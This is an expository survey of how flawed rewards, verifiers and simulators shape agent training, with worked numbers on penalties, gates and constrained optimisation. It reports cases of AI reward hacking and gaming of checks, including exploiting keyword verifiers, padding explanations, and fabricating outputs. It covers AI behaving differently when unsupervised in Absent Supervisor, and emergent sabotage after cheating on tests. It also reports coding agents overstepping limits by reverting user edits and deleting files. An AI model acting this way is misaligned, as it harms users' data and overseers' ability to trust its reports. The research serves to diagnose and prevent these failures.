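A language model can similarly take the place of software. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called Simia. OpenAI's o4-mini was given a description of the available tools, the format of their replies, an example run and the history of the current run. It wrote the reply to each tool call, then judged whether the agent had completed the task and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The replies were not based on stored data. In one example, the agent asked for a customer's details, and the simulating model invented an email address, a date of birth and a payment card.

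Training in this simulator worked surprisingly well. Li and colleagues took a small model that had already learned from simulated examples and trained it further on single-application office tasks. They then tested it on two- and three-application tasks in OfficeBench, an actual office software benchmark.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated examples only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
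| Followed by reinforcement learning in the actual software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Followed by reinforcement learning in Simia | 64.7% | 34.5% |

One likely reason is that the simulator's error messages were more helpful than those of the actual software. In one case, the software returned only a fixed failure message, while the simulator explained that a meeting clashed with a lunch break. On τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, reinforcement learning in Simia added smaller gains of 2.7 points for one model and 1.7 for another.

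These results show that a simulator can teach useful skills without copying the real software exactly. Because the tests measured task completion, they don't establish that the simulator's records stay correct. o4-mini both wrote the replies and gave the reward, so a mistake about what had changed could affect both. Li and colleagues caution that their simulator may introduce biases that differ from real deployments.

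*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models keep track of changes in a simulated system. Seven models were given the system's full current state, a tool call and the tool's source code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. A program ran the tool to obtain the correct answer. The test covers 400 calls from 167 systems.

The seven models predicted the state correctly at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10% to 23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy was 36% to 72% on calls with a single change, and no model exceeded 4% on calls with five. On calls with five or more changes, many models predicted no change at all. Overall, the models scored between 32.5% and 42.3%. A simulator that always predicted "no change" would score 25%, because 100 of the 400 calls leave the state as it was.

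These scores overstate the problem somewhat. A single wrong field makes the whole answer wrong, and some fields, such as timestamps taken from a clock, were impossible to predict. The main results also come from models running without extended reasoning. But the models often omitted side effects, the changes a call makes in addition to its main effect. If a simulator omits the fact that a payment also lowers a balance or sends a notification, a policy trained in it gets no information about that consequence.

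Liu and colleagues found that, on calls with at least three changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the state wrong. Neither an agent reading such a reply nor a judge reading only the transcript would see any sign that something was missing. The benchmark starts every call from a correct state, but a simulator in use has to build on its own earlier answers. If errors were independent, a simulator with 23% accuracy per call would keep a correct record throughout in only about 1% of runs with three state-changing calls.

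### Keeping the records in a database

Moving ten items from shelf A to shelf B in the warehouse changes two counts. A simulator that writes its replies as free text might confirm the move and later give A's count as 40, as if nothing had moved. Nothing forces the two replies to agree unless a separate program tracks the counts. If a database holds the counts, the simulator can make the move as a single transaction, which either subtracts ten from A and adds ten to B or does neither. The database can also reject any update that changes the total unless a delivery or shipment accounts for it. This rule would block the edit to B's count, which a free-text simulator might report as a success.

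A language model can still supply the rest of the simulation if a program rejects any change that breaks a rule. Zhang and colleagues generated websites this way.

A database enforces only the rules defined for it, so a rule about totals would not protect shelf C's reserved stock. The code that writes to the database can also be wrong, as in `refuel_data`.

Many tasks also involve a customer, and a language model usually writes the customer's messages even when a database holds the records. In an experiment with LOGIGEN, a system that generates tasks for training tool-using agents, training scores rose while performance with a different user simulator fell. The policy may have adapted to the habits of the simulated customer it trained with, such as how readily it volunteers an order number, and correct records don't prevent that kind of error.

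### What uncertainty estimates can catch

Developers can train several world models on the same recordings and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty, or train a separate network to estimate errors, as in HaWMPO. In the grasping example, suppose these methods revealed the standard deviation of 10 points, and the designer subtracted twice that from every unfamiliar prediction. The model would then have to overestimate an unfamiliar grasp by 40 points for it to look better than the familiar one. The chance that this happens for at least one of a hundred unfamiliar grasps falls from 90% to 0.3%. However, the penalty also hides real improvements, since a new grasp that succeeds 75% of the time would usually score below the familiar one.

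When a policy gets less reward for doubtful runs, training also tends to push it towards runs that are wrong but have a low doubt score. A test of the score on clips made before this training may therefore overestimate how well the score works afterwards.

Uncertainty estimates rely on differences between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so they don't detect a variable that was never in the data. One of WoVR's real tasks is to pick up a tomato, put it in a box and close the lid, which the system observes through a colour camera. If a firm grip bruised the tomato under its skin, the recordings would look the same as if it were undamaged. The predictions of several world models trained on those recordings would agree, and a score like HaWMPO's would be low because the generated frames would match the recorded ones.

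When a world model omits a variable, a penalty for uncertainty may still discourage harmful behavior at first. If the warehouse recordings contain only careful handling, the model's predictions about fast handling are likely to be uncertain, so the penalty would discourage fast handling. But that uncertainty comes from the unfamiliar speed rather than the risk of breakage, and it disappears once the developers retrain the model on recordings of fast runs. The retrained model then gives fast handling full reward, unless someone has opened the boxes and added the condition of their contents to the data.

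## What training experiments show

Researchers can measure the harm a flawed reward does by training a policy on it and scoring that policy on the intended reward. Most of these experiments use small artificial tasks or add a flaw to a correct reward, so that researchers can compute the intended reward.

### Larger networks and a blocked ramp

Pan and colleagues ran training experiments in 2022 with four simulators: road traffic, an epidemic, a diabetic patient's blood sugar and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each simulator and nine flawed versions in total. Some gave a relevant quantity the wrong weight, others replaced it with a related one, and one measured the right quantity over too small an area.

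In the best-known case, the policy controlled some of the cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward depended on average journey time, while the proxy used average speed. A small network learned to merge smoothly, but a larger one learned to stop its car on the ramp. This kept the highway clear and raised the average speed, but everyone behind the stopped car had to wait. If twenty cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and one stops while the others speed up to 22, the average speed still rises to 20.9.

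Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training, the precision of the available actions and the noise in the observations. More capable policies often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In several cases the true reward dropped abruptly at some level of capability because the policy switched to a different kind of behaviour. Tests on smaller networks would not have predicted these drops. The true reward also fell in the epidemic simulator when the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, which is the closest case to an omitted side effect.

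### Observed and hidden rewards

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) designed small test environments called *AI Safety Gridworlds*. In some of them, the agent trains on an observed reward while the program also computes a hidden reward, which includes a safety requirement that the observed reward omits. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted nine of the environments into text for language models. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible moves but did not state the goal or the rewards.

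The environment for side effects is Sokoban. The agent has to push a box out of its way to reach the goal, and some pushes leave the box permanently stuck. Only the hidden reward, not the observed one, subtracts points for a stuck box. Four large models attempted the task without training on it.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
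| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 | 9.5 |

Çağatan and Zhao do not consider these differences large, but their size depends on the penalty as well as on how often a model leaves the box stuck. In the original environment, the penalty is 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall. If the text version keeps these values, GPT-5-mini left the box stuck in at least 64% of its runs, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking did so in at least 95%. The prompt gave the models no reason to avoid this, so these figures reflect their default behavior.

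Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on four environments. The observed and hidden rewards differ in only two of these, Absent Supervisor and Boat Race. Sokoban was not one of the four, so the study has no training result for an omitted side effect.

In Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a forbidden tile. The observed reward penalises the crossing only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden reward always penalises it. After training, the two smallest models had a hidden reward near zero, far below their observed reward. At 7 billion parameters, two of three runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10, while the third stalled. At 14 billion, the observed reward was about 40 and the hidden reward about 25.

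Çağatan and Zhao describe the gap as narrower at 14 billion parameters, but by these rounded figures it is 15 points at both sizes. The original environment explains why it might stay the same. The penalty there is 30 points, and the supervisor is present in half of the runs. If reaching the goal earns about 40 by either route, three simple policies would average the following rewards.

| Policy | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
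|---|---|---|
| Always takes the shortcut | 25 | 10 |
| Takes the shortcut only when unsupervised | 40 | 25 |
| Never takes the shortcut | 40 | 40 |

The 7-billion-parameter results match a policy that always takes the shortcut, and the 14-billion-parameter results match one that takes it only when unsupervised. If so, the larger model learned the safe route but uses it only when the observed reward requires it. Çağatan and Zhao instead argue that the models settle on the shortcut before they discover anything safer. Averages can't distinguish the two accounts, but counting shortcuts separately with and without the supervisor would.

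In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track, but it earns observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The trained models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, this earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. The untrained Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and earned an observed reward of 24.1 and a hidden reward of 48.4. If the runs were of similar length, a model stepping back and forth would have gained very little observed reward by switching to laps.

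This also helps explain why none of the remedies Çağatan and Zhao tried worked. They gave the models credit for individual steps instead of whole runs, prompted them to explore, showed them more of their own past moves and added a bonus for varied output. These changes can help a policy find behaviour that earns more observed reward, but they can't make training favour a safer behaviour that earns the same or less.

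The untrained Qwen2.5 models scored near the minimum in all four environments and showed no comparable gap, so training on the observed reward created the gap. Training also raised the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden reward in Absent Supervisor, so the model learned something useful from the flawed reward, though less than it could have learned from the correct one.

A correct reward does not guarantee a good policy. In Island Navigation, where the observed reward includes the safety requirement, most of the smaller models learned to walk into the water. Drowning ended the run early and avoided the penalty for each further step, so it earned more reward than wandering without finding the goal.

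### Random errors in a verifier

The effect of a verifier's mistakes depends on whether the policy can influence them. If the mistakes are random, every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted and every correct answer is equally likely to be rejected, so the policy can't learn to write answers that make mistakes more likely.

*Rate or Fate?* analyses random verifier errors by modelling each question as a bandit, a repeated choice among general ways of solving the problem. The verifier gives wrong verdicts at fixed rates. Errors slow learning but do not change its end result as long as Youden's index, the pass rate for correct answers minus the pass rate for incorrect ones, is positive. If a verifier passes 80% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, the index is 0.5 and training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

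In an experiment on Python problems, accuracy rose when correct programs were more likely to pass than incorrect ones and fell when they were less likely to pass, as the theory predicted. The final scores fit the theory less well. In results that Gupta and Joshi compiled from the same work, the policy scored 20.8 after training with clean verdicts. With a difference of 0.3 between the two pass rates, it scored 16.0 when most errors rejected correct programs and 14.6 when most accepted incorrect ones.

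More computation may not make up for errors in the reward. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems, with random errors added to the verdicts on their answers. The errors lowered accuracy, and the loss persisted even with many more sampled answers per question. One possible reason, which Gupta and Joshi give for similar results elsewhere, is that training often penalizes the model for moving far from its original version. The model then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a noisier reward moves that point.

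Tolerance of incorrect rewards also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions and still raised Qwen2.5-7B from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although the bandit theory predicts only slower learning.

### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

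A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as a word or a format, so a policy can trigger the error more often by producing that feature. Egashira and colleagues compared the two types of error on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the right answer. With a correct verifier, training raised their models' accuracy from about 20% to about 90%. They then repeated the training with different errors added to the verifier.

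| Planted error | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Random wrong verdicts | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower progress, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to nearly zero |

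Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The two words had different effects because of what the models wrote around them. An answer that opened with "Certainly" usually went on to do the sum properly. An answer that contained "python" tended to include a short program and an invented output, because the model could not run the program, so training on this error taught the model to make up numbers.

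The "python" error was also rare at the start of training, so testing the verifier on the untrained model's answers would have found few mistakes. Egashira and colleagues also took the verifier that accepted answers near the correct one and changed it to accept errors in only one direction. This halved the range of wrong answers that passed, but the resulting policy was worse. Accepting errors in only one direction rewards the model for consistently guessing too high or too low, whereas errors in both directions roughly cancel.

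The initial error rate is a poor predictor of the damage. The rewarded pattern's conditional advantage and how often the untrained model produced the pattern mattered more. Rare patterns that came with bad work tended to disappear during training.

Hidden side effects are hard to classify in this scheme because a run can do the requested task well and still be unacceptable. If a run sends a correct payment request twice, whether it succeeded depends on whether the duplicate counts. Training could therefore raise the completion rate to nearly 100% while every run sent a duplicate, and a graph of completed tasks would show no collapse.

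Occasional access to a correct verifier helped with some of the planted errors. Using it on one step in ten restored progress where accuracy had levelled off, but the "python" case needed it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded word while also learning to do the sum correctly, because the correct verifier checked only the number and did not penalise the word. An occasional check that penalised duplicates might work better, since it would reduce the reward for sending them, but Egashira and colleagues did not test anything similar.

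### When extra items cost nothing

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies a gap much closer to a missing frame condition. Its tasks use programs that allow or block an action according to ten facts, such as the user's role or the destination of some data. A language model explains the program's decision by citing the facts that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of facts, so the researchers could compute exactly which facts mattered in each case.

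The exact reward combines two measures. Recall is the share of the necessary facts that the explanation cites, and precision is the share of the cited facts that matter. The reward is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. One of the flawed rewards uses recall alone, so citing irrelevant facts costs nothing.

Suppose three facts determine a decision. An explanation that cites two of them and nothing else has a recall of 0.67 and an $F_1$ of 0.80. An explanation that cites all three along with five irrelevant ones has a recall of 1 and an $F_1$ of 0.55. The recall reward is higher for the padded explanation, and the exact reward is higher for the shorter one. A model that knew which facts mattered would gain nothing from padding, since citing only those three also gives a recall of 1. But an unsure model can only gain recall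 by citing more facts. The same incentive makes it attractive to resend a payment request after a timeout.

Arunkumar and colleagues made seven flawed verifiers. One checks only whether the stated decision is correct. Another, the sufficiency reward, checks whether the cited facts are enough to determine the decision, so it also doesn't penalize padding. A third is the recall reward. Of the other four, one misreads some citations at random, one fails to distinguish related facts, one applies an outdated program with a missing rule, and one uses a language model to identify the citations. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the flawed rewards and scored every answer with the exact reward.

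The model started with an exact score of 0.731 on programs it had not trained on. The table gives its scores on such programs after 150 training steps.

| Training reward | Final score on that reward | Final exact score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 (two runs) | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Recall | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The model padded its explanations under both the sufficiency and recall rewards. The average number of cited facts rose from 6.1 to 7.4 with the recall reward, and late in one sufficiency run the model cited eight facts where only three mattered. When the reward depended on the decision alone, nearly every answer already stated the right decision and earned the full reward, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from.

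The other flaws mattered less. Random misreadings weakened the training signal. A reward that could not distinguish closely related facts still ranked most explanations correctly. Two runs that used this reward ended at 0.844 and 0.806. The language-model judge also did no measurable harm.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues estimated how often each verifier would prefer the worse of two explanations. The rate was 50% for the decision-only reward, 21% for sufficiency and 13% for recall. A higher rate did not mean a larger drop in the exact score. The decision-only reward ranked explanations no better than chance but lowered the score least of the three. The researchers could predict the kind of failure only by also checking whether the verifier scored too generously and how quickly its reward reached the maximum.

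In ten replication runs, training with the sufficiency reward always produced a lower exact score than training with the exact reward, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven. The size of the difference varied, and five preregistered attempts to explain the variation failed. The models were small, and they explained decisions instead of taking actions. Still, the experiment supports a narrow version of the concern about frame conditions. When extra items are not penalized, training can lead a model to add them even though a precise answer would receive the same reward.

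### How often training finds a gap

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose a flaw that their models could easily reach, but unplanned flaws also occur. *Gaia2* (2026), which describes a benchmark for software agents, reports that an agent in training learned to exploit the first version of its verifier by acting in ways that led the verifier's language model to pass incorrect runs. The verifier failed to check the requested work, rather than missing a side effect. The developers added a general check and saw no further exploitation of this kind.

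Models do not always find such a gap during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, Khalifa and colleagues gave eight models the chance to overwrite the tests that graded them, and only two learned to do it. In another experiment from the survey, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies discovered six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

The best evidence that a flawed reward can do little harm comes from a preregistered experiment in the same survey. The researchers trained one policy on short Python exercises from the MBPP collection, using its original tests, which accept some wrong programs. They trained another on the same exercises with stricter tests and the same amount of computation. The original tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper confidence limit of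 0.75.

Reward for wrong programs did not grow over 800 training steps. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, and training seems to have preserved some of them without adding new ones. This makes sense if each weak test misses a particular mistake on a particular exercise, because a policy can't use that mistake to pass other exercises. In the arithmetic experiment, by contrast, the word "python" worked on every question.

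Hidden side effects could resemble either case. AppWorld's tests accept a duplicate payment request in three training tasks, so a policy would have few opportunities to exploit it. The warehouse stock correction would complete any delivery, so a policy that discovered it could use it everywhere. A policy could also exploit a simulator fault across many tasks if they share the faulty tool.

The MBPP result also concerns capability, measured as accuracy on new problems, so it does not show that the original tests were harmless in every respect. Inspection showed that about half of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones were wrong, so training had rewarded real errors. In an agent that changes records, equivalent errors might add unrequested changes without reducing its ability to complete tasks.

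### The missing experiment

Abrich proposes testing for side effects directly by training one policy on AppWorld's original tests and another on the repaired tests, with the same amount of computation, and counting duplicate writes throughout training. Abrich did not run this experiment, and as of October 2026 no published study appears to have run it or an equivalent. For long agent tasks, Gupta and Joshi found only audits of flawed verifiers and no studies of training with them.

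An anonymous conference submission, *Dose–Response of Verifier Flaws in Synthetic Agentic RL Environments*, studies a setting closer to the one at issue here. Abrich reports that making half of its training verifiers too permissive lowered true capability by 7 points, a larger effect than in the MBPP experiment. But a policy could lose capability without making more unrequested changes, and vice versa.

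Zhang and colleagues trained policies on raw and repaired websites, but they also measured only task success, so their results are of little use for judging the effects of a reward that passes harmful runs. Arunkumar and colleagues used almost the right design. They compared a recall reward, which does not penalize extras, with an exact reward, which does, and counted the extras under each. However, those extras were citations in an explanation, not changes to stored data.

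In the AppWorld experiment, so few training tasks would use the affected payment template that the overall success rate would barely reflect duplicates. The researchers would have to count duplicates separately, both on those tasks and on new variants of the template. Because the original tests neither reward nor penalize a duplicate, the frequency of duplicates could also change by chance, so one training run with each set of tests would be weak evidence.

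Adding timeouts to the payment service would allow a more specific prediction. The original tests would then reward resending a request more than giving up, so duplicates should become more common during training. Under the repaired tests, the agent should learn to check for an existing request before sending another. If duplicates stayed rare under both sets of tests, the gap would matter less for training than the formulas imply.

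### Whether the habit carries over

A policy that learns to exploit one gap may also behave badly elsewhere. Arunkumar and colleagues found that padding carried over within the same kind of task. After training on invented programs, the model padded its explanations just as much on 14 programs adapted from publicly available access policies. The overall $F_1$ score on these programs did not reveal the padding, which the researchers found only by examining the citations.

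The closest evidence for wider effects comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to the tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code.

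It is uncertain whether a hidden side effect would have the same consequences. Abrich notes that studies like this one plant shortcuts in tests, graders or task data, and knows of none that plants hidden side effects. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable, though the model still cheated. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour depends on whether the model treats what it is doing as wrong. A model has plenty of reason to treat overwriting its own tests as cheating, but it may treat resending a payment request after a timeout as an ordinary retry. The habit of resending requests could still carry over to other payment systems, where customers would receive the duplicates.

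## Writing invariants into the reward

A reward covers an invariant only if breaking the invariant loses the policy more reward than it gains. The literature has no standard terms for the two halves of this requirement, so this section uses working definitions. A reward *detects* a violation if adding the violation to an otherwise correct run lowers the score by more than any extra steps alone would. It *deters* the violation if the best run containing it scores below the best acceptable run.

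The definition of detection does not count extra steps because a step penalty lowers the score of anything that takes time, including a duplicate payment request that the reward otherwise ignores. The definition of deterrence requires the comparison run to be acceptable because the warehouse reward has several gaps. Editing the count, for example, earns 0.99 and leaves shelf C alone. If that run could serve as the comparison, the original reward would already seem to deter taking C's stock.

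### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the designer subtracts 0.10 from any run that takes stock from shelf C. The reward now reflects the violation but doesn't deter it, because the run still earns 0.82, while carrying stock without this shortcut earns 0.80. The penalty has to exceed 0.12, the shortcut's advantage before the penalty. If the check detects the violation only with probability $p$, the penalty has to exceed $0.12/p$, which is 0.24 if the check catches half of violations and 1.20 if it catches one in ten.

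A penalty just above the threshold changes the policy slowly. At 0.13, honest carrying scores only 0.01 higher than taking from C. Under the natural policy gradient with a learning rate of 0.01, a policy that takes from C in 99 of 100 runs would need about 46,000 updates to bring that down to 50. With a penalty of 1, it would need about 520 updates.

The threshold also rises with the size of the task. If C held enough stock and the time saved grew in proportion, an order for a hundred items would save 1.20, and a flat penalty chosen for ten items would no longer deter the agent. Once the agent has taken one item, a flat penalty gives it no reason to leave the rest. A penalty of more than 0.012 per item avoids both problems.

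The $0.12/p$ rule assumes that the algorithm averages raw rewards, which GRPO does not do. In a group of eight where one run takes from C and the other seven carry honestly, the violating run scores 2.65 if the check misses it and −2.65 if the check catches it, for any penalty above 0.12. Its average score is $2.65(1-2p)$, which is negative only if $p$ is more than one half. A spot check on one run in ten would therefore fail to discourage a rare violation under GRPO, however large the penalty. Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the spread of rewards, restores the $0.12/p$ rule.

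### Six checks for the warehouse

The warehouse's invariants fit into a few lines of pseudocode.

```
start, end = records before and after the run
log        = every command, with the records just after it

requested  = end.B == start.B + 10
total      = end.A + end.B + end.C == start.A + start.B + start.C
allowed    = changed(start, end) is within {A, B, position, battery}
reserved   = entry.C == start.C, for every entry in log
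no_edits   = no entry in log is a stock correction
speed      = entry.gripper_speed <= limit, for every entry in log
```

The `requested` check is an assertion about the end state that also fixes a count, since it requires exactly ten more items, not at least ten. The `total` check is a conservation rule, and `allowed` compares the whole state difference with a list of permitted changes. The last three checks apply to the whole run. The table adds two routes to the original four.

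| Route | Counts at the end (A, B, C) | Checks that reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest carrying | 30, 15, 12 | None |
| Editing B's count | 40, 15, 12 | `total`, `no_edits` |
| Editing the counts of both A and B | 30, 15, 12 | `no_edits` |
| Taking from C | 40, 15, 2 | `allowed`, `reserved` |
| Borrowing from C and refilling it from A | 30, 15, 12 | `reserved` |
| Fast handling | 30, 15, 12 | `speed` |

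The double edit shows how a repair can move a policy from one shortcut to another. If the designer adds only the conservation rule, the agent can use two stock corrections to lower A's count by ten and raise B's by ten. This earns 0.98 and leaves the same counts as actually carrying the stock, so the designer can't distinguish the two by comparing counts at the start and end. The difference appears only in the command log, where the designer can also find borrowing from C.

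If the designer applied `total` after every command, the rule would have to count items in transit. Otherwise, even carrying an item legitimately would violate it, because an item in the gripper is on no shelf.

Fast handling passes every check on stock, so without a variable for breakage, only the speed limit can stop it. That limit is a proxy for breakage. If it is too high, goods break, and if it is too low, the reward punishes a robot that is fast but careful. Choosing a good limit requires measuring how often goods break at each speed in a real warehouse.

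### Comparing everything that changed

A list of permitted changes is usually shorter than a list of possible damage. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) bases a benchmark of 224 office tasks on this idea. Agents write code that calls replicas of four commercial services: Slack for messages, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. The benchmark copies every table before and after the run and identifies which records the run added, deleted or modified.

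Each task has a set of assertions, each of which specifies a type of change, a table, conditions on the fields and the number of records that should match. A separate list contains fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Every change must either match an assertion or involve only ignored fields; otherwise, the task's score is set to zero.

One task asks the agent to delete a misfiled copy of a text file about Argentina's economic crisis and add a tag to the correctly filed copy. The expected difference is one deleted file and one new tag. An agent that also removed another file would score zero. The expected number of records serves the same purpose as the count assertion that repaired AppWorld's dinner task.

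The comparison can cover only what the replicas store. A coworker can tell when the same notification arrives twice, but Pysklo and colleagues regard notifications, analytics and caching as irrelevant to the evaluation because the agent cannot see them.

A stricter method is to compare the final database with a single correct answer. In *τ-bench* (2024), the customer-service benchmark that preceded tau2-bench, the reward is

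$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 only if the final database is identical to the reference one, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 only if the agent gave the user all the necessary information. Pysklo and colleagues say that τ-bench does not check whether unrelated records changed, but this conflicts with the benchmark's own definition. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes the check as a comparison of hashes for all the tables that can change, and a stray edit to any of those tables would alter its hash.

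Counting records takes less work than comparing their contents. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a training environment for customer-support agents at Uber that compares the number of records at the end of a run with the number at setup. This check catches a spurious extra record but misses an edit to an existing record, or a deletion offset by a new record. The environment also compares the agent's actions with the reference as a multiset, which keeps repeats, so a duplicate would not disappear as it did in AppWorld's dictionary.

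Arora and colleagues added explicit constraints after finding problems with a reward based only on outcomes. They report that agents misrepresented constraints in about 40% of the runs that earned positive reward, and made up facts in about 3.8%. They do not explain how they counted these, and their case study does not compare policies trained with and without the added constraints.

### Turning the verdicts into a reward

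Policy-gradient training needs one number per run, so the designer has to combine the verdicts. The simplest method is a weighted sum,

$$R = r_{\text{task}} - \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the run breaks invariant $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the penalty. The weights can reflect that some violations are worse than others. But each weight has to exceed the most that the violation could save on any training task, and the designer may not know that amount. Below it, the weight acts as a price that the policy will pay.

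A gate needs no weights because it sets the reward to zero if the run breaks any invariant. Agent-Diff and τ-bench both do this by multiplication. In the warehouse, a run that uses C's stock loses its entire 0.92 if the check catches it, so the gate deters the violation even when the check is unreliable. With raw rewards and a probability $p$ of being caught, the shortcut's average is $0.92(1-p)$, which falls below 0.80 once $p$ exceeds about 13%.

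A gate that sets the reward to zero when a run breaks an invariant can encourage violations if compliant runs sometimes earn less than zero. In the warehouse, a compliant run that times out earns −0.20, so a policy that cannot yet carry items reliably would score higher by breaking an invariant. A violating run should score no higher than the worst compliant run. A gate also gives the policy no incentive to limit the damage after an accidental breach, since further damage doesn't lower the reward.

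Constrained optimisation sets a limit on violations and lets the training algorithm find the penalty. The designer asks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected task reward $J_R(\pi)$, subject to $J_C(\pi) \le d$, where $J_C(\pi)$ is the expected number of violations per run and $d$ is the limit. The usual method forms the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d),$$

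with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ that acts as the penalty. Training alternates between two updates. One changes the policy to increase $L$, and the other raises $\lambda$ if violations exceed the limit and lowers it if they are below.

Suppose a fraction $x$ of the runs take from C and the rest carry honestly. The Lagrangian is then

$$L = 0.80 + 0.12x - \lambda(x-d).$$

While $\lambda$ is below 0.12, the policy can increase $L$ by taking from C more often, so violations exceed the limit and $\lambda$ rises. Above 0.12, the policy shifts back to honest carrying, and once violations fall below the limit, $\lambda$ falls. The multiplier therefore settles at or oscillates around 0.12, the threshold the designer would otherwise have calculated by hand.

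The damage from a poor check is harder to see with this method than with a fixed penalty. If the check detects one violation in ten, the multiplier rises to 1.20, as it should, but the limit applies only to detected violations. A limit of 1% then allows violations in 10% of runs.

The limit also applies to an average. Three of AppWorld's 90 training tasks use the dinner template, so a policy that sent a duplicate request in every run of those three would have an overall rate of 3.3% if training sampled all tasks equally. A 5% limit on the whole set would permit this. Separate limits for each template would not, but each template would need enough runs for a reliable estimate.

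### Protecting users' edits at OpenAI

The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained a coding agent to keep one frame condition, which is to leave the user's edits alone. It reports that OpenAI's Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a run. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during reinforcement learning, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. On OpenAI's test of avoiding destructive actions, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 0.75, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70 and GPT-5-Codex 0.66. These scores come from different models, so they don't isolate the effect of this training.

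The simulated user is as important as the reward, because the policy can't learn from a rule against reverting someone's edits if no training run contains such edits. The simulated user also complicates the check. Comparing only the start and end states would count the user's changes against the agent, so the check has to record who made each change.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training, plus prompting in the command-line tool to have the model clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI then trained agents to undo their own changes after long runs while protecting simulated user work. This training combines a postcondition (the agent's changes are gone) with a frame condition (the user's work is intact).

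OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did this significantly better than GPT-5.4. But when OpenAI tested both models on recorded internal coding work, GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work was its own. Nearly all the misbehaviour in that comparison was of low severity. The cards' accounts of this training do not give the size of the reward or explain how OpenAI combines it with the task reward.

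OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid overwriting data without relying on extra cautious prompts. After the release, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had deleted users' files in a handful of cases, The Decoder reported. In these cases, the model had full access to the computer and no sandbox. It tried to change the variable that stores the home directory's location and deleted the whole directory by mistake.

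According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, the system card warned that the model could assume an action is permitted unless someone has explicitly prohibited it. An allowed set applies the opposite default. In September 2026, OpenAI said its newer GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, including those that lose data.

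### What one number hides

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives two scores for its overwriting test. One counts runs that avoid overwriting the user's data, and the other counts runs that also complete the task correctly. The last column divides the second score by the first, on the assumption that both come from the same runs.

| Model | Avoids overwriting | Avoids overwriting and completes the task | Completion among runs that avoid overwriting |
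|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 | 53% |
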